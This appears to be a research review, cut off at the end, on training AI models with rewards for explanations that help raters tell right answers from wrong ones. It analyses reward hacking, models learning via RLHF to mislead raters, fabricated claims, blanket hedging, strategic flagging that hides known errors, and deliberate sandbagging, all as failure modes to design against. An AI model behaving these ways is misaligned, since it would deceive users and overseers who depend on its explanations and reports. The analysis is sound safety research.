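# Rewarding AI explanations for helping raters tell right answers from wrong ones, and how that reward can be gamed

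## Rewarding an explanation for helping a rater judge correctness

Language models usually give an answer together with some reasoning, such as the steps of a calculation, an argument for one reading of a text, or a few supporting facts. People use that reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer. Developers can train a model on that decision, for example by rewarding explanations that lead a reader to accept a right answer or reject a wrong one. This reward ought to make the model's mistakes easier to catch. It might also teach the model bad habits, since some ways of leading a reader to the correct judgement have little to do with explaining well.

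Suppose a model is asked what a $50 coat costs after a shop raises the price by 20% and then cuts the new price by 20%. The right answer is $48, but the model answers $50 and explains that the rise and the cut cancel out because they are equal and opposite. A rater with half a minute to spare and forty more items to judge finds this sensible and accepts it. Now suppose the model gives the same answer but explains that the rise adds $10, which is 20% of $50, and the cut takes off $10, also 20% of $50. This explanation shows the mistake, which is that the cut should be 20% of $60, so the same hurried rater has a decent chance of catching it.

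Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) formalize this situation in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. The *question* is the coat problem and the *answer* is "$50". The *explanation*, which they call a justification, is the reasoning shown with the answer. The model's hidden reasoning does not count. The *rater* is a person or another language model who reads the question, answer and explanation and returns a *verdict*, accept or reject. The *ground truth* is whether the answer is correct, and a label is someone's record of that.

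### Three rewards

A developer could reward the model when the answer is right (a correctness reward), when the rater accepts the answer (a persuasion reward), or when the rater's verdict matches the ground truth (a discrimination reward).

| Answer | Verdict | Correctness reward | Persuasion reward | Discrimination reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Reject | 1 | 0 | 0 |
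| Wrong | Accept | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Reject | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The persuasion and discrimination rewards are the same when the answer is right and opposite when it is wrong. If the reader accepts the "cancel out" explanation, it gets the persuasion reward but not the discrimination reward. If the reader catches the slip in the other explanation, that explanation gets the discrimination reward but not the persuasion reward. Neither gets the correctness reward, because both give the same wrong answer, $50, and that reward doesn't depend on the reader's verdict.

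Researchers have built versions of all three rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small model on grade-school maths with two of them. Their correctness reward was 1 when the final number matched the reference answer. Their persuasion reward was the log-probability that an evaluator model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. The nearest version of the discrimination reward is the scheme for trivia questions in *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024). It ranks outcomes by whether the listener accepts the answer: right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected tie for best, followed by right answers rejected, then wrong answers accepted. The two outcomes that score zero in the table's final column are therefore not equally bad in this scheme.

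### Why not simply reward persuasion?

The choice of reward matters much more when raters cannot check answers for themselves, which is often the case. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the general problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise systems that may outperform their supervisors on the skills the task needs. Lack of time can have much the same effect as lack of expertise. In one of their tasks, people had five minutes to answer questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

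Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) measured this difficulty in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high-school graduates answers to hard entrance-exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. When shown only the answer, participants judged correctly 53.8% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding an explanation that argued for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0%, but also raised acceptance of wrong ones from 54.2% to 58.0%. With an explanation that argued both for and against the answer, participants accepted 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones. Palod and colleagues call this the only format that improved both figures, but in their results summaries of the model's reasoning also improved both, by less. Each format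 was tested on only 25 people with eight problems each, so differences of a few percentage points are weak evidence.

Other experiments with people had similar results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), explanations raised agreement with correct answers but lowered participants' own accuracy to 17.2% when the model was wrong. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) planted errors in a model's reasoning about moral situations and asked 800 people whether the reasoning contained a mistake. They flagged 69.0% of contradictions but only 39.4% of omissions, and they also flagged 15.5% of the reasoning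 that had no planted errors. A confident tone made them less likely to flag anything.

None of those experiments trained a model on the rater's response. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a reward scores each one, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward is nearly always a stand-in for something harder to measure. Reward hacking happens when training raises the measured reward while performance on the actual goal gets worse. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a model on maths with another model as the only judge, and found that a model learns to exploit a flaw in the reward only if it already produces the relevant kind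 of output and the judge rewards it. They saw exploitation only on hard problems, where a cheating output may be the only one in its batch to receive any reward.

Rewarding persuasion invites hacking, because a convincing error earns as much reward as a correct answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed this with human raters. The paper distinguished whether an answer was correct, whether a person approved it, and the automatic score that stood in for human approval during training. On questions about long passages, with three minutes per verdict, training barely changed correctness, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the score imitated human judgements of arguments. On programming problems, with ten minutes each, that share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Models trained on correctness misled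 people far less often when they were wrong.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found the same pressure in models that played the prosecutor in historical criminal trials and were rewarded for shifting a model juror's belief towards conviction. Against a sceptical juror, one model went from about one fabricated claim per trial to more than six after 100 training steps. A prosecutor argues for conviction whatever the facts, so this is a harsher setting than asking a model to explain an answer it may well have got right. In that milder setting, Rentschler and Roberts's persuasion reward first raised accuracy on grade-school maths from roughly 30% to above 90%. With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, and the model's solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion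 is that this is the correct answer".

The discrimination reward removes the incentive for all of this. An explanation gets no reward for fooling the rater about a wrong answer and full reward for exposing the error. In theory this is a considerable advantage, but there is much less evidence about the effects of training with this reward. Zhu and colleagues proposed a measure of how well explanations let raters judge correctness, but in April 2026 they listed training objectives that directly optimise for this as future work. The experiments on persuasion rewards show what goes wrong with that alternative, but they don't show that the discrimination reward works.

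### Scoring the rater's verdicts

A rater accepts or rejects an answer that is either right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. Accepting a right answer is a *true positive*, and rejecting one is a *false negative*. Rejecting a wrong answer is a *true negative*, and accepting one is a *false positive*, the outcome that matters most for safety.

Plain accuracy, the share of a rater's verdicts that match the ground truth, can be a very misleading measure of how well the rater judges correctness. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on 90% of questions. A rater who accepts every answer without reading anything scores 90%. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the share of right answers that the rater accepts and the share of wrong answers that the rater rejects. The rater who accepts everything gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, which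 averages to 50%, the same score expected from tossing a coin.

Suppose a more careful rater sees 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, accepts 81 of the right answers and rejects 6 of the wrong ones. Plain accuracy is 87%, lower than the blind accepter's. Balanced accuracy is 75%, which better reflects that this rater catches errors. A discrimination reward that gives equal credit for every correct verdict rewards plain accuracy, unless the designer reweights it.

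The *Matthews correlation coefficient* is the correlation between verdicts and ground truth. Writing TP, TN, FP and FN for the numbers of true and false positives and negatives, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews coefficient runs from −1, for verdicts that are always wrong, to 1, for verdicts that are always right. Random verdicts average zero, and by convention a rater who always gives the same verdict also scores zero. The careful rater scores about 0.42. If that rater judged 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones, with the same accuracy on each kind as before, balanced accuracy would stay at 75% but the Matthews coefficient would rise to about 0.52. The coefficient is lower for the original batch because only 6 of the 15 rejected answers were wrong, which made a rejection weak evidence of an error. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews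 correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, prefer the coefficient for judging two-way classifications in general. For comparing explanations across models with different error rates, balanced accuracy has the advantage that it doesn't change when only the error rate does.

Some raters give a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no, and an answer counts as accepted if their confidence is above a chosen cut-off. The *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the true positive rate (the share of right answers accepted) against the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers accepted) as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. If a change in wording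 lowers the rater's confidence in every answer by the same amount, the rater may accept fewer answers, both right and wrong, at a given cut-off, but the curve stays the same.

### Who picks the answer, and who knows the truth

Experiments on this subject differ in whether the model that earns the reward also chooses the answer, which affects what their results can show. In LACIE, the same model answers the trivia question and decides how sure to sound. Zhu and colleagues instead kept each answer fixed and rewrote only the explanation. Similarly, in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) used a "translator" that had to write out another model's rough working clearly, keeping the same reasoning and answer.

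A discrimination reward is as high when the rater rejects a wrong answer as when the rater accepts a right one. A model that picks its own answers could therefore earn the reward by giving obviously wrong ones. Having the model explain a fixed answer prevents this, but the model can still hardly point the rater towards an error it has not detected.

The other choice is where the ground-truth labels come from. A persuasion reward needs no labels, which is a large part of its appeal, but a discrimination reward needs one for every verdict it scores. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used the reference answers that came with their trivia questions, and Bowman and colleagues used existing dataset labels in place of experts when they tested their participants. The best reason to involve a rater when the developer already has the answers is that the model might learn to show its mistakes on those questions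 and keep doing so on questions without known answers. Only experiments can show whether this happens.

Labels could also come from another model. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a model judge with no access to reference answers supplied the reward for maths training. After 100 steps, the trained model solved 76.8% of problems on the MATH500 test, against 76.9% with a real answer key and 72.8% with random rewards. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, training with the answer key gave better results, 13.1% against 10.8%. These models were trained to solve problems, not to explain them, so the results are evidence only about whether a judge can replace an answer key. A discrimination reward carries an added risk, because if the labeller and the rater make the same mistake, the model is rewarded for an explanation that confirms it. A few true labels may help a lot. When Rentschler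 and Roberts gave their evaluator the correct answer on 1% of training prompts, the late collapse in accuracy largely disappeared.

Even with perfect labels, a model can game a discrimination reward. It might express doubt about every answer alike (*blanket hedging*), which gives the rater no information about any particular answer. It might point out only the errors or doubts that raise its reward and omit others that are just as real or more important (*strategic flagging*). A model that chooses its own answers might also deliberately give worse answers than it could because their faults are easy to see (*sandbagging*).

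## What the reward pays for, in theory

Whether hedging, flagging or sandbagging raises the reward depends on how the developer turns the rater's responses into a number. Four obvious choices are raw accuracy, balanced accuracy, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), and a score for the probability that the rater states. All four give full marks to a rater who separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but they score doubtful answers differently, and each can be gamed in its own way. The numbers below are illustrative unless a source is named.

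### Four versions of the reward

Let π be the share of the model's answers that are right. The rater accepts a share t of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. If the rater gives a probability instead of a verdict, r is the stated probability that the answer is right. G is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Reward | Formula | What earns the most |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | πt + (1 − π)(1 − f) | The rater accepts answers that are more likely right than wrong |
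| Balanced accuracy | (t + 1 − f) / 2 | The rater accepts answers that are more likely to be right than the average answer |
| AUC | P(r for a right answer > r for a wrong one) + ½ P(the two are equal) | The rater ranks answers by their chance of being right |
| Brier score | 1 − (r − G)² | The rater states each answer's actual chance of being right |

The third column is for a model that has access to p, the chance that a given answer is right. If the reward is raw accuracy, the average reward is p when the rater accepts the answer and 1 − p when the rater rejects it, so acceptance is better whenever p is above one half.

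Balanced accuracy gives a right answer a weight of 1/(2π) and a wrong one a weight of 1/(2(1 − π)), where π is the model's average accuracy. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p/(2π) when the rater accepts it and (1 − p)/(2(1 − π)) when the rater rejects it. The two are equal when p = π, so acceptance is rewarded more only when the answer is more likely to be right than the model's average answer. If the model is right 90% of the time, an answer with an 80% chance of being right has a higher expected reward when the rater rejects it. A developer whose main concern is missed errors might tolerate that, but most users wouldn't.

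AUC depends only on the order of the rater's probabilities. A rater who says 51% for every right answer and 50% for every wrong one gets a perfect score, although those probabilities would be useless to anyone who took them literally. If the rater gives only yes-or-no verdicts, AUC equals balanced accuracy.

The Brier score does depend on the level. If an answer has chance p of being right and the rater states r, the expected score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)². Only the last term depends on r, so the expected score is highest when r equals p. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other statement gives a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is the log of the probability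 the forecaster gave to what happened. Raw accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because a forecaster who believes 51% has the same expected score after saying 99%.

Statisticians designed these scores to reward forecasters for their own forecasts, but here the score rewards the model for the rater's forecast. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a reward of this kind. A reader reads a passage written by the model, then gives probabilities for the possible answers to a related question. The model's reward is the log of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. This is the same as the fourth reward in the table, except that the reader forecasts an answer instead of judging one already shown.

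A developer can make a proper score improper by rescaling it. Weather forecasters often use *skill scores*, which measure where a forecaster's performance falls between that of a reference forecast and a perfect one. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, so forecasters can raise them by hedging. For skill scores based on the Brier score, the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

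### A rater who reasons well

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models what a sender can achieve by choosing what a receiver gets to know. The sender fixes in advance what evidence each situation will produce. The receiver knows this plan, updates on the evidence correctly, and then acts in her own interest. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants convictions, a judge wants just verdicts, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge would acquit everyone if she had no evidence and convict only the guilty 30% if she had full evidence. The prosecutor's best plan is an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. The judge is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting each of the 60, and the model assumes that an indifferent judge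 does what the prosecutor prefers. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The prosecutor earns a persuasion reward. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender's best plan depends on the shape of the curve that plots the sender's expected reward against the receiver's belief. Full disclosure is best if the curve is convex, meaning it bends upwards, and disclosing nothing is best if it is concave. The prosecutor's curve is neither, because it steps from 0 to 1 at a belief of one half, and the best plan is to disclose some of the truth and leave the rest ambiguous.

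A model that earns a discrimination reward is in the prosecutor's position. Suppose the rater believes that an answer has chance μ of being right and accepts it if μ is above one half. The expected raw accuracy is the larger of μ and 1 − μ, so its graph against μ is a V with its lowest point at one half. The expected Brier score is 1 − μ(1 − μ), and its graph is a smooth U. Both curves are convex, so full disclosure maximizes the model's expected reward. The same condition determines whether a score is proper. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some technical exceptions, a score is proper exactly when an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function of the forecast, and strictly proper exactly when that function is strictly convex.

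The best theoretical argument for the discrimination reward is that a model gains nothing by hiding what it knows from a rater who reasons well. The argument requires the rater's standard for a good verdict to match the reward's, and under balanced accuracy the two can differ. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and the rater, sensibly, rejects only answers that are more likely wrong than right. The model gets more reward if the rater rejects an answer with an 80% chance of being right, but a rater who knew that figure would accept it. The model therefore does better to attach the same vague warning to this answer and to one it knows is wrong. If the warning covers equal numbers of both kinds, the rater puts the chance that each is right at 40% and rejects both. The conflict goes away if the developer picks the training examples so that half of the answers are right, since the rater's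 cut-off and the reward's are then both one half.

### Hedging everything

A rater who reasons well would also ignore a doubt that comes with every answer, because it doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Real raters may react to it anyway. In the extreme case, the hedging is so heavy that the rater rejects everything, so t and f are both 0 and balanced accuracy is (0 + 1 − 0)/2 = 0.5. This is no better than a coin toss, and a rater who accepts everything gets the same score. So does a rater given any message that makes them accept right and wrong answers at the same rate.

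Rewarding the rater's raw accuracy gives no such protection. If the model is right on only 30% of a hard set of problems, it earns 0.7 by hedging so that the rater rejects every answer.

Milder hedging can raise balanced accuracy too. Suppose 60% of answers are right and the rater is too trusting, accepting 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. The model then adds the same expression of doubt to every explanation, and the rater becomes stricter, accepting 84% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones.

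| | No hedging | Every answer hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 95% | 84% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 70% | 45% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.625 | 0.695 |
| Raw accuracy, if 60% of answers are right | 0.690 | 0.724 |
| Raw accuracy, if 90% of answers are right | 0.885 | 0.811 |
| AUC | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The AUC figures come from a standard simple model of the rater. The rater's confidence in right answers follows a bell curve, and confidence in wrong answers follows another of the same width, centred 1.12 standard deviations lower. The rater accepts any answer whose confidence is above a fixed cut-off. Both columns of the table fit this model almost exactly. The hedging lowered the rater's confidence in every answer by about 0.65 standard deviations, so the ROC curve is unchanged and the rater can tell right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

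More hedging would raise balanced accuracy slightly, to a peak of about 0.71, where the rater accepts 71% of right answers and 29% of wrong ones. Hedging beyond that point lowers it, eventually back to 0.625, where the rater accepts only 30% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Training on this reward would therefore teach the model to hedge just enough to correct the rater's excess trust. If the rater started out too suspicious, training would teach the model to sound more confident about everything.

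If the reward is raw accuracy, the benefit of hedging depends on how often the model is right. In this example, hedging makes raters reject another 11 in every 100 right answers and catch another 25 in every 100 wrong ones, so it raises accuracy only if fewer than about 69% of the answers are right. AUC doesn't reward this hedging.

The Brier score rewards blanket hedging up to a point. If 60% of answers are right, a rater who gives every answer a 90% chance of being right scores 0.67 on average. Hedging that lowers every estimate to 60% raises the score to 0.76, but hedging that lowers them to 40% brings it back down to 0.72. A rater who gives every answer the same probability can't score above 0.76 here, so a higher score requires information about particular answers.

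Some of this is legitimate, because an over-trusting rater who becomes stricter does make fewer mistakes. But a notice telling people to be more careful could have the same effect, and people who see the same doubts every day may well stop reacting to them. The rater in training is often a fixed model whose responses don't fade with repetition, so the reward can keep reinforcing these doubts even after they would have stopped working on people.

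Over-trusting raters are common enough for this to matter. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 1,860 steps in leading models' solutions to recent olympiad problems, then tested 29 models as checkers. Weaker checkers marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-4.1's scores, for example, imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and caught only about 14% of the incorrect ones. The best checker, GPT-5, reached a balanced accuracy of 86.5%. If a weak checker were the rater, hedging every explanation could correct a lot of misplaced trust, and rewriting experiments by Zhu and colleagues suggest that this can do at least as well as hedging only the least confident explanations.

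### One word instead of an explanation

A model with some information about its own errors can earn more than one that hedges on every answer, and it can do so without explaining anything. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that, for any signal, a sender can earn the same amount with one that only recommends an action, which the receiver then follows. If the reward is based on verdicts, the model can therefore earn as much by saying only "accept" or "reject" as by writing a page of reasoning.

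Suppose that the model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and labels each one "sure" or "unsure" according to its confidence. Of the 70 labelled "sure", 56 are right, while only 4 of the 30 labelled "unsure" are. The rater learns to accept the "sure" answers and reject the "unsure" ones, which means accepting 56 right answers and rejecting 26 wrong ones, for 82 correct verdicts. Raw accuracy is then 0.82, against 0.69 for the trusting rater in the table above who had no such signal, and balanced accuracy rises from 0.625 to 0.79. Even the Brier score reaches 0.85 if the rater states 80% for "sure" and 13% for "unsure".

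The 14 remaining errors are wrong answers that the model had high confidence in. Without the signal, a rater who accepted 70% of wrong answers would have accepted about 10 of them. With it, the rater accepts all 14. The signal is still a clear improvement overall, since it cuts the total number of errors accepted from 28 to 14. But the rater is now more likely to accept the errors that the model fails to detect, because the signal endorses them and the rater has learned to trust it.

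Kamenica and Gentzkow's result applies in its simple form only if the receiver has no private information, but an explanation is useful exactly when the rater has some. A rater who reads the working may notice a slip that the model missed, as in the coat problem. Suppose full working would let the rater catch 4 of the 14 hidden errors without rejecting any more right answers. Raw accuracy would then be 0.86, of which the bare signal already earns 0.82, or about 95%. Full working would still earn the extra 0.04, so the reward doesn't favour silence. But the incentive to write good explanations is small compared with the incentive to flag, and it vanishes if longer working also makes the rater reject a few more right answers.

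A bare flag can convey only what the model knows. Kamenica and Gentzkow make the same point about senders in general, who can blur the most informative signal they could produce but can't improve on it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, give some idea of how low this limit can be. They asked a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence in its answers to questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. The AUC of its stated confidence was 0.54, barely better than chance. After training that rewarded accurate confidence, the AUC was 0.69, and it averaged 0.68 on other kinds of questions. Training on correctness alone gave 0.50.

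An AUC of 0.69 makes for a weak flag. Under the bell-curve assumptions used above, a rater who relied on the flag alone could reach a balanced accuracy of at most 0.64, below the 0.71 the trusting rater could reach unaided with a better cut-off. If the flag and the rater's own impressions were independent, a rater who combined them could reach about 0.75. For a model this poor at detecting its own errors, blanket hedging is the easier way to raise the reward. Flagging becomes the better strategy as detection improves, so stronger models may fail in a different way from the small ones researchers usually train.

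### When should the rater believe a flag?

An AI can write a word like "sure" as easily when it is wrong as when it is right, and the rater can't check it. Economists call such messages cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a well-informed sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's. In equilibrium, where each side responds as well as it can to the other, the sender in effect divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in. Under some further assumptions, communication is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

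The persuasion reward creates an extreme conflict of interest between the model and the rater. If any wording won more acceptances than another, the model would use it for every answer, and raters could soon no longer use it to tell right answers from wrong ones. A sensible rater should therefore ignore the model's claims of confidence. Under a discrimination reward based on raw accuracy, the model and the rater both gain from a correct verdict, so the rater has good reason to believe the flag.

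This changes if the model also gains from acceptance. Let the reward be 1 for a correct verdict plus a bonus a whenever the rater accepts. A developer may add such a bonus unintentionally by rewarding user satisfaction, if people are happier with answers they accept. Acceptance now earns p + a on average and rejection earns 1 − p, so acceptance earns more whenever p is above (1 − a)/2.

When the model is certain that an answer is wrong, p is 0. Pointing out the error earns 1 and getting the rater to accept it earns a, so concealing a known error earns more once a exceeds 1. A smaller bonus can still lead to strategic flagging. With a = 0.4, the cut-off is 0.3, and the model does best to flag answers with less than a 30% chance of being right and keep quiet about those with a 30% to 50% chance. Anyone who checked the flags would find them mostly accurate, and would have to look at the unflagged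 answers to discover the problem.

In the example with 100 answers, each answer in the doubtful group has a 13% chance of being right, so once a passes about 0.73 the model stops flagging that group and marks every answer "sure". A rater who works this out learns nothing from "sure" and can only go by the overall rate of 60%. Accepting every answer then gives a raw accuracy of 0.60 instead of 0.82 and lets all 40 errors through. A rater who still believes the flags also accepts every answer, so the result for the user is the same, but that rater doesn't know that 40% of the accepted answers are wrong. A fixed rater model that learned to trust flags under the old reward would keep trusting them.

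Explanations have an advantage over flags here because they can include claims that a rater can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, an economics paper, sorts most theories of direct communication into those where the sender can say anything and those where the facts are verifiable, so the sender can withhold them but can't lie about them. "I am sure" belongs to the first kind, while "20% of $60 is $12" is closer to the second because a rater can quickly check it. A rater who suspects an acceptance bonus should therefore give little weight to tone, give more to the steps that can be checked, and treat a missing step as a reason for doubt.

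### Answering badly on purpose

So far, the model has chosen only the message. If it also chooses the answer, it can use that choice to make the rater's job easier too.

A model that does its best on 100 questions might get 80 right. If the rater accepts 95% of the right answers (76) and catches 30% of the errors (6), 82 of its verdicts are correct and the reward is 0.82. Suppose 50 of the questions are easy, so the model gets them all right and the rater accepts them all. The model could keep those answers and write something plainly wrong for the other 50, such as a negative price for the coat. The rater would accept the first 50 and reject the rest, so every verdict would be correct and the reward would be 1.0, although the model would be right on only 50 questions instead of 80.

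Balanced accuracy strengthens the incentive to use the half-and-half strategy, which still earns 1.0 while honest effort earns 0.625. Under raw accuracy, a model could earn 1.0 even more crudely, by giving a plainly wrong answer to all 100 questions.

The obvious remedy is to add a bonus b for each right answer. Honest effort then earns 0.82 + 0.8b and the half-and-half strategy earns 1 + 0.5b, so honest effort earns more only if b is greater than 0.6. With a bonus of 0.5, the model would still earn more by giving up on half of the questions.

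The bonus needed to discourage sandbagging depends on the question. If an honest attempt is right with probability p, and the rater judges it correctly with probability q, it earns q + bp on average, where b is the bonus for a right answer. A plainly wrong answer earns 1, so b must exceed (1 − q)/p for honest effort to earn more. On the 50 harder questions above, honest effort is right 60% of the time and the rater judges it correctly 64% of the time, which gives the same threshold of 0.6. If the model has a 20% chance of being right and the rater judges correctly half the time, the threshold rises to 2.5. The incentive to sandbag is therefore strongest on the hardest questions, where a developer would most like the model to keep trying.

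The same problem arises wherever someone earns money for accurate predictions and can also influence the outcome. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) gives the example of a company prediction market on whether a product will be released successfully, which may give employees a reason to sabotage the release. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) considers an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result. Suppose the best action leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes, while a bad action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under a version of the Brier score, an honest expert expects a score of 0.1 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one.

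Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that payment schemes without this flaw all amount to giving or selling shares in the project to the expert, who then profits when the decision turns out well. For a model that answers questions, the equivalent of a share is a bonus for a correct answer. Such a scheme can also reward an honest estimate of how well the decision will turn out, but it can't strictly reward accuracy about anything else without distorting the recommendation.

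Damani and colleagues used a reward of this form, with no rater involved, to train a model that stated its own confidence q. The model earned 1 for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty (q − G)². They noted that a model could sandbag, avoiding the penalty by giving answers certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence, but proved that it would gain nothing by doing so. If a model has chance p of being right and states it honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p and is never below the zero that a deliberate error earns. The reward can also be rewritten as 2qG − q², which fits Oesterheld and Conitzer's description. Stating confidence q amounts to buying 2q shares for a total price of q², with each share paying 1 if the answer is right.

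Damani and colleagues show that the bonus for a right answer must be at least as large as the maximum difference between the penalty for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one at the same stated confidence, q. For the Brier penalty this difference is 1 − 2q, so a bonus of 1 is always enough. For the logarithmic penalty it is log((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough. With a logarithmic penalty and a bonus of 1, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns more than an honest attempt that has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

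In experiments, the Brier version behaved as the theorem predicts. On the multi-paragraph questions, the trained model was right 62.1% of the time, against 63.0% for a model trained on correctness alone. This is encouraging evidence about a related reward, but the proof doesn't carry over to a discrimination reward, where the penalty depends on the rater's probability r, not the model's own. With a bonus of 1, an honest attempt that has probability p of being right earns p² − (r − p)² on average, which is negative whenever r is more than twice p. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right and a trusting rater puts it at 90%, the honest attempt earns −0.09. A plainly wrong answer that the rater puts at 0% earns 0, so an over-trusting rater brings back the incentive to sandbag.

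Competition may be another solution. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* shows that having several agents compete in a zero-sum game to predict the results of a decision removes their incentive to steer the decision towards whatever is easiest to predict.

The simplest solution is still to lock the answer before the model writes its explanation. The model then can't affect its bonus for a right answer, so it has no incentive to sandbag, and nobody has to find the right bonus. Hedging and flagging work as before. The drawback is that a model that discovers a mistake while writing the explanation can point it out but can't correct it.

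## How well raters judge correctness from existing models' explanations

How much a model could gain by hedging or flagging depends on how easily explanations sway its raters and on how well it detects its own errors. Researchers have measured both in models trained without a discrimination reward. Zhu and colleagues made the most direct measurements, and studies of human readers help interpret them.

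### Two verdicts on every answer

Raters can reach a correct verdict without help from the explanation, because some answers are easy to check on their own. Zhu and colleagues therefore collect two verdicts on each answer. The rater sees only the question and the final answer in the answer-only condition, and also sees the explanation in the answer-plus-explanation condition. The first verdict sorts the answers into four cells, and the second shows whether verdicts in each cell change when the rater can read the explanation.

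| Cell | Answer | Verdict without the explanation | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive (TP) | Right | Accept | Keeps the rater's trust |
| False negative (FN) | Right | Reject | Wins the rater over |
| True negative (TN) | Wrong | Reject | Leaves the rater unconvinced |
| False positive (FP) | Wrong | Accept | Exposes the error |

The score for a cell is the share of its answers that the rater judges correctly with the explanation, and v_bal is the plain average of the four:

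v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4.

The cells are named for the rater's first verdict, so a high false-positive score is good. It means explanations often expose errors the rater would otherwise have missed.

Giving right and wrong answers equal weight serves the same purpose as in balanced accuracy. Balancing on the first verdict as well keeps a large number of easy answers from hiding the results on hard ones. If the same rater gives both verdicts and the explanations never change a verdict, v_bal is 0.5, because the rater scores 1 in two cells and 0 in the other two. A score above 0.5 then means that explanations correct a larger share of the wrong first verdicts than they overturn of the right ones.

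Zhu and colleagues used three small commercial models as raters: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The raters could think for up to 256 tokens (roughly 200 words) before judging a bare answer, but had to reply "Yes" or "No" at once when they saw an explanation. This combination matched human verdicts best. But because the raters could think in only one of the two conditions, v_bal, as they report it, can't isolate what the explanation adds for any one rater. It can still be used to compare one set of explanations with another.

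The human verdicts came from 19 university students, who judged answers to 40 competition problems from MATH500. Each student judged eight answers with explanations and eight without, with up to four minutes for each and no scratch paper. They were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% of the time with them. That difference is about four verdicts out of roughly 143 in each condition, which is too small to show that explanations did harm. A large benefit looks unlikely, at least for students who had passed an entry test in spotting errors of this kind.

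The model raters seemed to benefit far more, with explanations raising their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8% when they had to reply at once. But the 55.0% is low because Zhu and colleagues picked the problems so that a model's instant verdict on the bare answer was wrong half the time. When they could reason before replying, the same models reached 85.0% from the bare answer. The models' agreement with the students was moderate in the two conditions that Zhu and colleagues adopted, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for bare answers and 0.50 with explanations (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

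### When an explanation gives people something to check

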